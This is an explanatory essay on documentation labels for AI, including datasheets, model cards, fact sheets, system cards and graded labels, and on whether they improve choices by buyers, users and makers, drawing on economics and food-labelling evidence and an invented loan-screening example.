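# Model cards, datasheets and nutrition-style labels for AI, and whether they help people decide

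## What documentation labels for AI contain

A documentation label is a structured statement that accompanies an AI model, a dataset or a finished product and describes what it is, how well it works and what its limits are. The best-known kind is the model card, a document of a page or more about a single trained model. Other kinds cover a dataset or a whole product containing many models, and some reduce the information to a letter grade or a badge. The provider, meaning the company or person that makes the system available, usually writes the label. Several of the main formats date from 2018, when researchers at Google, Microsoft, IBM and universities made four proposals between March and October, borrowing from electronics, food packaging and product certification.

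The word "label" can also refer to a mark showing that a particular piece of content was AI-generated, such as a watermark in an image or a tag under a video, or to a notice that a customer is chatting with a machine. Neither includes information about how often a system makes mistakes, or for whom, so they are of little use to a person choosing between two systems.

### What the provider knows and the buyer does not

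Suppose a vendor offers a small lender LoanScreen, a model that recommends approving or refusing loan applications. The vendor knows which past loans were used to build the model, which tests it did well on and which tests nobody ran. The lender sees only a sales page and, after signing, the model's recommendations.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, lists credit applications among the high-stakes uses for which accuracy alone is not enough to earn trust. It describes a gap in expertise as well as information, because data scientists build AI services but the customers tend to be software developers, who cannot easily judge them. It also cites the "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars withdraw,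 leaving the bad ones. A believable statement of quality would let the better sellers stand out.

Sometimes the provider does not know either. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, cite tests of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men and wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, recount that Joy Buolamwini, one of the two researchers behind those tests, had earlier found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her own face. They add that the documentation for such models, where it existed, contained very little about performance. A label that only passed on what the companies already knew might not have helped, so most of the formats also list things for the provider to find out.

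### Labels for data

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues proposed similar datasheets for datasets. Their version has a little over fifty questions, in seven groups that follow a dataset from conception to maintenance.

| Group | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, for what task, and with whose money |
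| Composition | What one record represents, how many there are, whether they are a sample and of what, what is missing, which subpopulations appear and in what shares |
| Collection | How and when the data came in, who gathered it and for what pay, whether the people in it knew and consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the creators removed or altered, and whether the raw data survives |
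| Uses | What people have used it for so far, and what nobody should use it for |
| Distribution | Licence, fees, export controls and other restrictions |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, where errors are listed, what happens to old versions |

For LoanScreen, the most revealing of these is probably the one about sampling. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a table of past loans has no outcomes for anyone the lender turned away. A model built on that table is based only on approved applicants, and a buyer who does not ask about the sample will not find this out.

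Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for two main groups, the people who create datasets and the people who use them. They advise creators to go through all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they opposed automating the process because creators benefit from having to think. They also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers distributed them among the relevant stages. They state plainly that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset before it enters their registry.

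The Dataset Nutrition Label takes a different household object as its pattern, the "Nutrition Facts" panel that the United States Congress made compulsory on many foods in 1990. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, wrote it for data specialists at the moment they choose data, before any model exists. In an online survey they ran, 74% of respondents came from organisations with no explicit best practices for examining data before building on it. Their prototype has seven modules:

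- metadata (file name, size, licence, share of missing cells), the only compulsory module
- provenance, with contacts and version history
- a description of each variable
- simple statistics for each variable
- plots of any two variables against each other
- synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset
- correlations with outside data that count as "ground truth", such as a census

Software can produce the label's statistics and plots, so making a label is much quicker than writing a datasheet and requires much less reflection. The prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows. The later version that Consumer Reports describes offers more advice. Along with panes for general information and metadata, it has a matrix of suitable and risky uses, a pane on the risks of drawing inferences from the data, and small badges for quick questions such as whether the data had an ethical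 review.

### Model cards, and the trouble with averages

Good data can still yield a poor model. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, designed the model card as the companion to the datasheet. A model card has nine sections and should run to one or two pages. The right-hand column of this table is an extract from a card for LoanScreen, and every detail in it is invented.

| Section | What belongs in it | LoanScreen |
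|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Version 2.1, March 2026; decision-tree model |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developers had in mind; uses out of scope | First screening of personal loans, with review by a loan officer. Not for mortgages or business loans |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Age and type of employment. Ethnicity is relevant but absent from the test data |
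| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Share of correct recommendations; share of good borrowers refused. Refusal at a predicted default risk above 20% |
| Evaluation data | Which test data, why, and how prepared | 10,000 past loans from three lenders; borrowers repaid 9,000 |
| Training data | The same detail if possible; if not, at least the mix of groups | Proprietary; 4% of borrowers self-employed and under 25 |
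| Quantitative analyses | Results for single groups and for combinations of groups | 92% correct overall, with a breakdown by age and employment |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps against them | A wrong refusal can push a household toward costlier credit |
| Caveats and recommendations | Whatever the other sections missed | No outcomes for applicants whom the lenders refused |

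The section on quantitative analyses is the heart of the proposal. Here is LoanScreen's breakdown, as the percentage of correct recommendations in each group.

| | Under 25 | 25 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 90% of 1,200 | 94% of 7,600 | 93.5% of 8,800 |
| Self-employed | 68% of 400 | 88% of 800 | 81.3% of 1,200 |
| Everyone | 84.5% of 1,600 | 93.4% of 8,400 | 92% of 10,000 |

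LoanScreen is wrong about nearly one in three young self-employed applicants, but a lender who saw only the bottom right-hand figure would think well of it. With only 400 applicants in this group, their errors have little effect on the average. If the model had been right about all of them, overall accuracy would have risen only from 92% to 93.3%. Breaking the results down by age alone (84.5%) or employment alone (81.3%) shows some of the problem but greatly understates it. The group's 68% accuracy is somewhat uncertain because it is based on 400 cases, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 63% to 73%, is well below the average.

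Accuracy also counts refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one as the same error, though the two matter to different people. Suppose 320 of the 400 young self-employed borrowers repaid, and LoanScreen would have refused 112 of those 320. That is 35% of the good borrowers in the group, where the figure for all good borrowers might be 7%. The 92% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because 9,000 of the 10,000 borrowers repaid and a program that approved everybody would be right 90% of the time. Among the young self-employed, approving everybody would be right 80% of the time, which is more often than LoanScreen.

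Mitchell and colleagues ask for results by combined groups, such as Black women, and illustrate why with a lawsuit. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women lost a case against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and Black people, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were male factory workers.

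"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. One is for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When it classed someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. The other is for a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Its first version did poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did much better, so a card for one version would mislead a user of the other.

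Mitchell and colleagues named a wide readership for a two-page document, from machine-learning engineers and software developers to policymakers, purchasing organisations and the people affected by a model's decisions. They conceded that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that cards would soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

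Model cards have since become the standard way to describe a model on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) finds that their writers focus on capability and reliability and tend to pass over fairness and explainability. In the United States, a since-repealed federal rule required similar documentation for predictive tools in certified medical record software, with 31 items known as source attributes.

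### Fact sheets and system cards

A lender seldom buys a model on its own. LoanScreen might use figures that another program extracts from payslips, apply a cut-off that a manager chose, and pass its results to a fraud check. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a service that translates speech into speech in another language, which may use separate models for recognition, translation and synthesis that the customer doesn't see. They point out that a service can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe, and that the reverse is also possible.

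Their answer, the FactSheet, describes the service as the customer meets it. It follows the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets a standard, usually on the strength of the manufacturer's own tests. Its items fall into five groups:

- the statement of purpose, including what the output is for
- basic performance, with test data, methods and results
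- safety, which here takes in fairness, explainability and how the service copes when new data differ from the training data
- security against deliberate attack
- lineage, a record of versions, retraining and the data behind each

A FactSheet is intended for the developer at the customer's firm. It goes beyond the model card by letting suppliers add test results but not remove any, and by requiring a new version for each change to the service. Puhlfürß and colleagues note that, of the three documentation frameworks they compared, only fact sheets cover how a provider keeps a model accurate after release.

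Arnold and colleagues wanted the scheme to be voluntary at first, perhaps followed by outside certification where the stakes are highest, as already happens with children's toys. They also argued that suppliers should not choose the measures and test conditions, since they may pick flattering ones. But a voluntary declaration without agreed tests leaves that choice to the supplier.

The term "system card" has had two rather different meanings. Meta used it in 2022 for an interactive explainer. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes its parts: a diagram of how the components fit together, links to a model card for each model, and a walk through the system with one example input. The pilot covered the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) justifies going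 beyond model cards on the grounds that the same image classifier may help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another. The company hoped that both experts and ordinary users would understand the cards, and in June 2023 it published 22 of them for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2023). *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) similarly argues that firms building on other people's models have to manage risk that arises in the whole system, which a card about one component does not cover.

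Companies that build the most capable models now publish a long report, called a system card, with major releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. It covers training data, chemical and biological risks, the model's ability to act autonomously and to speed up AI research, hacking ability, safeguards against misuse, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, and scores on dozens of capability tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and used outside testers for some. It did part of this work under a framework that it also uses to meet legal duties in California and the European Union.

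The card for the preceding models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, was 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The reviewer reads these documents routinely but admits to skipping parts. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic added a list of corrections, some of them to charts that had the wrong model's name. A document this long has room for nearly everything the 2018 proposals asked for, but it is more than a hundred times as long as the original model card, and a small lender is unlikely to read it.

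### Grades and seals

A rating label is a graphic that places a product on a scale, as the European Union's energy labels do for refrigerators and Nutri-Score does for food. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) studied a prototype for AI models that sets the quality of a model's predictions against the resources it consumes. They think model cards and fact sheets are still too technical for many of the people who have to choose a model, so they designed the label for managers, customers, and developers without a background in machine learning.

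Sixteen volunteers, 11 of whom rated themselves as AI engineers or experts, were shown labels for two image-recognition models. One said approvingly that it "looks like I'm looking for a washing machine at the store". Another liked being able to decide immediately. These are first impressions from interviews with people who were curious enough to sign up, and none of them had to live with a choice made from the label.

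A seal is simpler still, a mark that a product either has or lacks, showing that it passed some check. Arnold and colleagues list several from other fields, such as a parenting organisation's Seal of Approval for toys that families have tried out, and CoreTrustSeal, a certificate for data archives. A seal's value depends on what the check involved and who carried it out, but the seal usually doesn't include this information.

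LoanScreen could honestly carry both a rating label and a seal. The label might show an A for accuracy, with a threshold of 90%, and a B for energy use. The seal might read "Fair Lending Tested", which a product earns if its accuracy for men and for women differs by less than three percentage points.

| What the lender might want to know | Model card | Rating label | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it compares with a rival at a glance | Hard, if the two cards use different measures | Easy, if both are on the same scale | Only whether each has the seal |
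| Overall accuracy | 92% | A | Absent |
| Accuracy for young self-employed applicants | 68% | Absent | Absent |
| Which way the errors fall | 35% of good borrowers in that group refused | Absent | Absent |
| Uses to avoid | Mortgages, business loans | Absent | Absent |
| Energy use | Not a standard field | B | Absent |
| Gap between men and women | Only if the provider tested it | Absent | Under three points |

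Everything on the rating label and the seal is true, but neither shows the group on which the program does poorly. The label averages over everyone, and the check behind the seal looked at sex but not at age or employment. Even a program that approved every applicant would be right 90% of the time and earn the same A.

Still, the model card has an advantage only if the lender reads as far as the breakdown by group and understands it. A purchasing manager with ten minutes to compare six products may do better with six grades than with six cards, so the choice of format depends partly on who is expected to read it.

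### Metadata for software to read

Datasheets and model cards are mostly prose, which programs have trouble searching or checking reliably. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts the description of a dataset into a fixed machine-readable structure. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, divide it into four layers. For a table of past loans they would work roughly like this:

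- the dataset metadata layer holds the name, description, version and licence
- the resource layer lists the files and where they are
- the structure layer sets out the records and fields, so that a program knows that one column is income and another is age
- the semantic layer marks what the fields are for in machine learning, such as which column is the outcome to predict and which rows belong to the test set

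Croissant's extension for responsible AI adds fields for topics from datasheets and similar documents, including how people labelled the data and information relevant to fairness. Software is the immediate user of Croissant metadata. A dataset search engine can filter on its fields, and standard machine-learning tools can load the data without custom code.

Version 1.1 of Croissant, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, adds a record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it, along with permissions that a program can check. An AI agent gathering training data could discard the loan table without human review because its tag allows only non-commercial use. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, up from about 400,000 reported by Akhtar and colleagues.

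Much of that growth has come from large repositories that build the metadata into their platforms, and tools such as the one in *Croissant Baker* (2026) now generate it for medical and other restricted data that nobody may upload. Automatic generation is very different from the slow, manual reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted. A program can confirm that the field for collection dates holds a date, but not that the date is right or that anyone thought about the people whom the lenders turned away.

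### From a label to a better decision

Many things have to go right before a label in any format improves someone's choice. One example involves the loan officer who will work with LoanScreen and the model card that includes the 68% figure.

1. The officer has to see the card, which may sit on the vendor's website while the officer works in the lender's own software.
2. The officer has to read it, at least as far as the breakdown by group.
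3. The officer has to understand it, and for instance not take "68% correct" to mean that 68% of young self-employed applicants default.
4. The officer has to believe it to the right degree, which means neither waving it away as marketing nor treating an untested claim by the vendor as settled fact.
5. The officer has to act on it, say by taking a second look at those applications, and must have the time and the authority to do so.
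6. The card has to be true of the system in use. If the vendor has moved on to version 2.2, or the lender has changed the cut-off, or local applicants differ from those in the test, the figures may no longer hold.

If each of the six steps went right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about a quarter of cases (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Real steps are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to be careful with a study that measures only one step. A label can also help without most of the chain, because a vendor who has to fill in the table may notice the 68% and repair the model before any lender sees it.

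Reliance means acting on a system's output, which is different from saying that one trusts it. An officer who complains about LoanScreen in every staff survey but still approves whatever it recommends relies on it heavily. The fifth step succeeds when reliance is appropriate, meaning that people rely on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Here that would mean mostly following LoanScreen on salaried applicants over 25 and looking harder at the young self-employed. Even then, overruling the model helps only if the officer judges those cases better than it does.

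Overtrust is trusting or relying on a system more than its quality warrants. The opposite error is ignoring a system that would have helped. Fischer and colleagues say the aim is for people's trust to match how trustworthy the system is. A label that makes everyone trust LoanScreen a little more could therefore improve decisions about the 7,600 older salaried borrowers and worsen them for the 400 young self-employed ones.

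## The view that labels help users choose better systems

Some researchers expect labels to help people choose AI systems, much as energy grades help shoppers choose refrigerators. On this view, bad choices come mostly from missing information, and more buyers would pick the better system if they could compare the systems' quality at the time they choose.

Holland and colleagues argue that labels help people choose better datasets. Teams tend to examine a model closely only after they have built, trained and released it. If it turns out to be biased, they have to go back to the data, their work is wasted, and the model may already have hurt someone. A label on the dataset would let them find the problem before they start building. Fischer and colleagues make a similar argument for their rating label for finished models.

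Some economists go further and argue that sellers of good products will disclose their quality even if no law requires it. They start from the case where nobody can disclose anything.

### How hidden quality spoils a market

The lemons problem, which Akerlof (1970) described for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*, can also arise for software. Suppose four vendors offer loan-screening models, and the lender knows what the four models are worth but not which vendor has which. Each vendor will accept no less than 80% of its model's worth.

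| Vendor | Yearly worth to the lender | Least the vendor will accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| B | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| C | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| D | $10,000 | $8,000 |

A model picked at random is worth $25,000 on average, so the lender will pay no more than that, and seller A leaves. The other three models are worth $20,000 on average, which is too little for B, so B leaves too. The average then falls to $15,000, and C leaves. The lender ends up with the worst model, although it would have paid A's price for the best one.

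The market does not always collapse like this. Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, uses the same 80% margin for cars worth $2,000 if good and $1,000 if bad. Good cars still sell as long as no more than 40% of the cars are bad. In Akerlof's own example, however, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or less. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. That is less than the price, so nobody buys.

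Unlike a used-car seller, a software vendor can supply another copy of a model at almost no cost, so a low price may not drive a good model off the market at once. Quality is more likely to suffer in the next version, because a vendor who cannot prove that its model is better has little reason to pay for better data. Akerlof points out that in such markets the rewards of good quality go mainly to sellers as a group. He also lists existing remedies, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and barbers. A label might serve the same purpose if buyers can believe it.

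### Why good sellers would disclose

Now let each vendor publish a label, at no cost, that the lender can check for free.

1. If nobody publishes, every model sells for at most $25,000. A publishes and can charge up to $40,000.
2. The lender knows that the three silent vendors' models are worth $20,000 on average. B publishes and can charge up to $30,000.
3. The two vendors still silent average $15,000. C publishes and can charge up to $20,000.
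4. Only D is silent, so the lender knows that D's model is the worst and offers at most $10,000. D would gain nothing by publishing.

Economists call this process unraveling. Autor describes it as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, because good products lower the price of bad ones.

The result does not depend on competition. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a single seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Grossman had in mind new products, which consumers know little about and which only one firm may sell for a short time.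 Many AI products fit that description.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If AI buyers behaved this way, even voluntary labels would be enough, because buyers would also learn from missing labels.

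### Which assumptions are doubtful for AI

Unraveling requires claims that buyers can verify, which is probably the weakest part of the argument when it comes to AI. Grossman's examples are the number of oranges in a box and the weight of a diamond. His counterexample is a doctor who declares "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to check. A figure on a model card is more precise than the doctor's claim, but much harder to check than the number of oranges in a box. To confirm that LoanScreen is right about 68% of young self-employed applicants, a lender would have to collect several hundred such loans and wait to see who repays. Buyers can't simply assume that labels are honest, because some app makers have put false entries in their own privacy labels.

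Grossman offers a way around the problem. If a car's construction is hard to judge but a breakdown is easy to observe, the seller can guarantee the car against breakdown. An AI vendor could similarly promise a lender a refund if the model's error rate among the lender's customers exceeds the rate on the label.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. Filling in a form costs little, but the tests behind it may cost a lot, especially tests on small groups. Suppose a credible label costs each of the four vendors $5,000. A and B still gain by publishing. C needs $16,000, but it would keep only $15,000 of its $20,000 price if it published, and would get at most $15,000 if it stayed silent alongside D. C therefore leaves the market even though its model is worth selling. Costs like these would fall hardest on small vendors and cheap models.

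Buyers must also notice when information is missing and assume it is bad. A standard form helps, because an empty row for "results by group" is easier to spot than a topic missing from a sales page. But people may be much less suspicious than the theory requires. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, made hygiene grades voluntary for restaurants. County inspectors did the checking, so a restaurant could get a credible grade just by agreeing to one. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones. The researchers' best explanation is that a very good restaurant can show confidence by declining a grade. A famous AI developer might reason the same way, in which case a missing label would not indicate a bad model.

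The argument also assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products and that all buyers agree on which product is better. Some AI providers have never run the relevant test. If buyers cannot tell these providers from those hiding a bad result, they can no longer assume the worst when a result is missing, and not testing can even become the safer choice for a provider. Buyers' needs also differ, so a model that suits a lender with mostly salaried customers may be a poor choice for one that serves market traders. Mandatory fields and outside checks would deal with some of these problems, but the label would then depend on more than sellers' self-interest.

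### Evidence from restaurants and privacy policies

One experiment has tested labels in a simulated AI market, but supporters mostly rely on evidence from other products. Their best-known precedent is Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also estimated that hospitalisations for foodborne illness fell by 20%, using the rest of California as the comparison.

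Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalysed the illness figures with more data and concluded that the 20% decline does not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. They found the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply, where they still found a marked decline compared with central and northern California, but an insignificant one compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern counties are surely the fairer comparison because they went through the same outbreak, so the health benefit looks unproven. The finding that customers responded to the grades remains, and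 it matters more for a theory about choice.

Online evidence also supports this view. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with Yelp and the City of San Francisco, estimates that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert only for the worst restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%.

Privacy labels are a closer parallel to AI labels, since privacy policies, like AI documentation, are long technical documents that few customers want to read. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft designed a "Privacy Nutrition Label" and tested it on users against other formats. Holland and colleagues report that people using the label found information faster and more accurately, understood it better and enjoyed the task more. However, finding information is an early step in choosing a service,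 and these results don't show that people went on to pick the more private one.

Holland and colleagues also cite surveys about the original "Nutrition Facts" panel. More than 80% of consumers reported looking at it when deciding what to buy or eat. Five years after the law passed, about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of what they read. These surveys rely on people's accounts of their own habits, so experiments on food labels are more useful.

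### Two trials of front-of-pack food labels

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a compulsory label for the front of food packages. It rates saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high, and gives each as a percentage of a recommended daily limit. *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA* (Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues, 2026) compared this label with three alternatives and with no label, in an online randomised trial with 13,929 American adults. Participants tried to pick the healthiest of three products, rated foods from 1 (very unhealthy) to 7 (very healthy) and chose a snack for themselves from a set of 12.

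| Label | Picked the healthiest product | Change in choosing a snack high in fat, sodium or sugar | Health rating of a sugary soft drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | (baseline) | 1.84 |
| FDA proposal | 83.4% | −5.3 points | 1.99 |
| Same, without percentages and with "High" in red | 88.8% | −8.0 points | 2.67 |
| One box listing everything that is high | 79.6% | −6.1 points | 2.08 |
| A separate black mark for each thing that is high | 84.6% | −13.0 points | 2.04 |

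Guessing would give 33% in the first task, so people without a label did little better than chance. All four labels more than doubled the share of correct answers. The effects on choice were much smaller but still useful. Every label also made the soft drink look slightly healthier, especially the version with "High" in red. Lemmon and colleagues suspect a "health halo" because the drink is high in sugar but low in fat and sodium, and two reassuring words may partly offset the warning.

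These results probably overstate somewhat how much the labels help, because the researchers explained the labels before most of the tasks and participants were likely paying closer attention than they would in a shop. Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*. They gave 5,636 adults a $35 budget in a simulated online grocery with about 5,300 products, and scored the healthiness of each basket out of 100. The comparison group saw stars only on healthier products, as many American shoppers already do, and averaged 58.5.

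A label similar to the FDA's made no difference to the overall score (−0.04 points). Boxes warning of high levels did not significantly improve it, though people bought slightly fewer of the products that carried them. A five-step scale on every product, from "poor" in red to "best" in green, raised the score by 2.4 points. Grummon and colleagues cite earlier research linking a two-point difference to a 14% lower risk of cardiovascular disease. Participants generally noticed the unsuccessful labels more than the five-step scale and rated them as more helpful and trustworthy, so good reviews from users are weak evidence that a label works.

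It is less clear who benefits. Grummon and colleagues found no difference by income, education or nutrition literacy. But in Boston University's *When Is More Information Actually Helpful?*, the marketing researcher Andde Indaburu describes research on France's A-to-E Nutri-Score, including a field study of more than 200,000 fast-food meals. The grades improved the choices of middle-class customers but not those of less privileged customers, which if anything got slightly worse in the field study. Although 85% of consumers said the label helped them eat better, it mainly changed the choices of people who already cared about nutrition.

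### Simple labels and detailed ones

These trials are awkward evidence for model cards, because the only label that improved the whole basket put everything on one scale, and the FDA's proposed label did better without its percentages. If shoppers struggle to combine three facts about a frozen meal, a lender may struggle to use the many facts on a model card.

Supporters can reply that this is an argument about design, and the trials partly support them. Separate black marks worked better than one box containing the same warnings, perhaps because people could count them. A label's usefulness seems to depend on how much work the reader has to do rather than how many facts it includes. A short label can also link to a longer one. The prototype that Fischer and colleagues showed to practitioners has a grade at the top, four measurements below it and a code to scan for more.

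Still, a grade's usefulness also depends on what it measures. Of the two models in those interviews, MobileNetV3Small got an A and EfficientNetB4 got a C, although MobileNetV3Small identified 63% of test images correctly and EfficientNetB4 identified 81%. MobileNetV3Small got the better grade because it used about a third as much energy and ran faster, both of which raise the grade. A buyer who needed accuracy and relied on the grade would have chosen the less accurate model.

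Nutrition labels have an advantage over AI labels because most people who read them want roughly the same thing. Buyers of AI want different things, and the software behind the prototype lets them change how much each measurement counts. That helps buyers who already know what to prioritise, but two buyers with different settings may see different grades for the same model.

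## The view that labels work through makers and professional buyers

LoanScreen's model card could help loan applicants even though few of them will ever read it and the loan officer may not either. Before publishing the card, the vendor has to measure the model's accuracy for each group, and a manager who sees 68% beside "self-employed, under 25" may send the model back for repair. Once the card is public, a regulator or a customer can compare its figures with the model's actual performance. The lender's purchasing and compliance staff, whose job includes reading such documents, can also compare the card with a rival's and write its figures into the contract. Hospital governance teams that vet clinical software have a similar role.

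On this view, a label can help people who never hear of it. But this works only if the vendor writes the card while the model can still change, the card's claims are precise enough to test, and the buyer can choose another vendor.

### What developers notice when they write

Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to make dataset creators think about their assumptions and whom the data might harm. Mitchell and colleagues likewise hoped model cards would change how developers analyse their models.

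Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool called DocML to help data scientists write model cards. Data scientists often work in notebooks, which mix code, results and comments. DocML adds a panel beside the notebook with the sections of a model card, a short description of each and links to good examples. It points out empty sections when the writer exports the card, and it can link a section to the code it describes.

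The researchers told 16 data scientists about model cards, then randomly assigned eight to work with DocML and eight to work without it. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete a card, and another 20 to build a new model from the same data and update the card. The card they started from lacked most of its sections and contradicted the code in three places.

Three of the eight participants with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One described the sensitive information the model used and how the model might affect two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. This difference could easily be chance. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would be in the DocML group one time in ten. One of the three also got DocML only at the end of the second task, because of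 a technical fault.

DocML did not help people catch mistakes. Each group of eight participants had 24 contradictions to find in total, and the group with DocML corrected nine while the group without it corrected ten. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lab experiment is a poor test of nudging, since everyone in it had just heard about model cards. They also measured what participants wrote, and someone can write that a model uses race without deciding whether it should.

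Karen Boyd's 2021 study found that datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in training data. Those engineers were reading a datasheet, so the study provides little evidence about how writing one affects the author. It is still plausible that writing documentation makes developers think, but DocML provides only weak support for this.

### Food makers and their recipes

Food is a better place to look for effects on makers, because researchers can compare what is in a product before and after a label is introduced. In 2019 Shangguan and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 60 intervention studies of food labeling. Labels cut people's calorie intake by 6.6%, and they led manufacturers to cut the sodium in products by 8.9% and the artificial trans fat by 64.3%. The evidence on recipes is much thinner than the total of 60 suggests, because the sodium estimate comes from four studies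 (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 17.3%) and the trans-fat estimate from three (37.5% to 91.1%).

Trans fat is the most impressive case. The United States made manufacturers list it on food labels, and *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* cites a market analysis in which the average trans fat content of processed foods fell by 49% between 2007 and 2011. Even someone who had never looked at a label would have eaten less of it. The label may not have caused the whole drop, since New York City was restricting trans fat in restaurants in the same period. Manufacturers could also print "zero" on anything with less than 0.5 grams per serving, so they had little reason to go much below that amount. LoanScreen's seal would create a similar incentive. A vendor whose model had a four-point gap between men and women would want to reduce it to just under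 three points and might then stop.

Chile put "high in" warnings on the front of packages. *Changes in Nutrient Declaration after the Food Labeling and Advertising Law* found that energy, sugar and sodium all fell in the country's most popular packaged foods between 2013 and 2019, with sugar falling the most. Pastries, desserts and ice cream hardly changed, probably because their recipes are harder to alter. But the researchers took these quantities from the labels, and compliance with Chile's labelling rules is only about 70% to 80%. Model cards also rely on what providers report, so an apparent improvement over several years might mean that providers improved their models or just that they chose easier tests.

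The kind of label seems to matter too. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 39 articles about how manufacturers responded to labels. Some labels interpret the nutrition numbers, for instance with stars or warnings, and all but one of the articles on these found that manufacturers changed their recipes. Two studies of labels that only state the numbers found no such change.

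This weakens the case that labels can work unread. If manufacturers respond mainly to labels that shoppers can understand at a glance, they are probably responding to shoppers, or at least to the fear of losing them. A model card looks more like the plain kind of label, so its writer will feel similar pressure only if someone with influence over the provider is likely to read it, probably a regulator or a professional buyer.

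### Holding providers to their claims

Once a figure is published, other people can check it. If LoanScreen's card states 92% accuracy and the lender's own records show 80%, the lender has some basis for a complaint. *AI System Disclosures*, from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, treats datasheets, model cards and system cards as material for holding developers to account. It calls for model cards to cover "off-label" uses too, which the developer does not intend but can predict. A vendor that has listed mortgages as a likely misuse cannot credibly claim that it didn't foresee a lender using the product for them.

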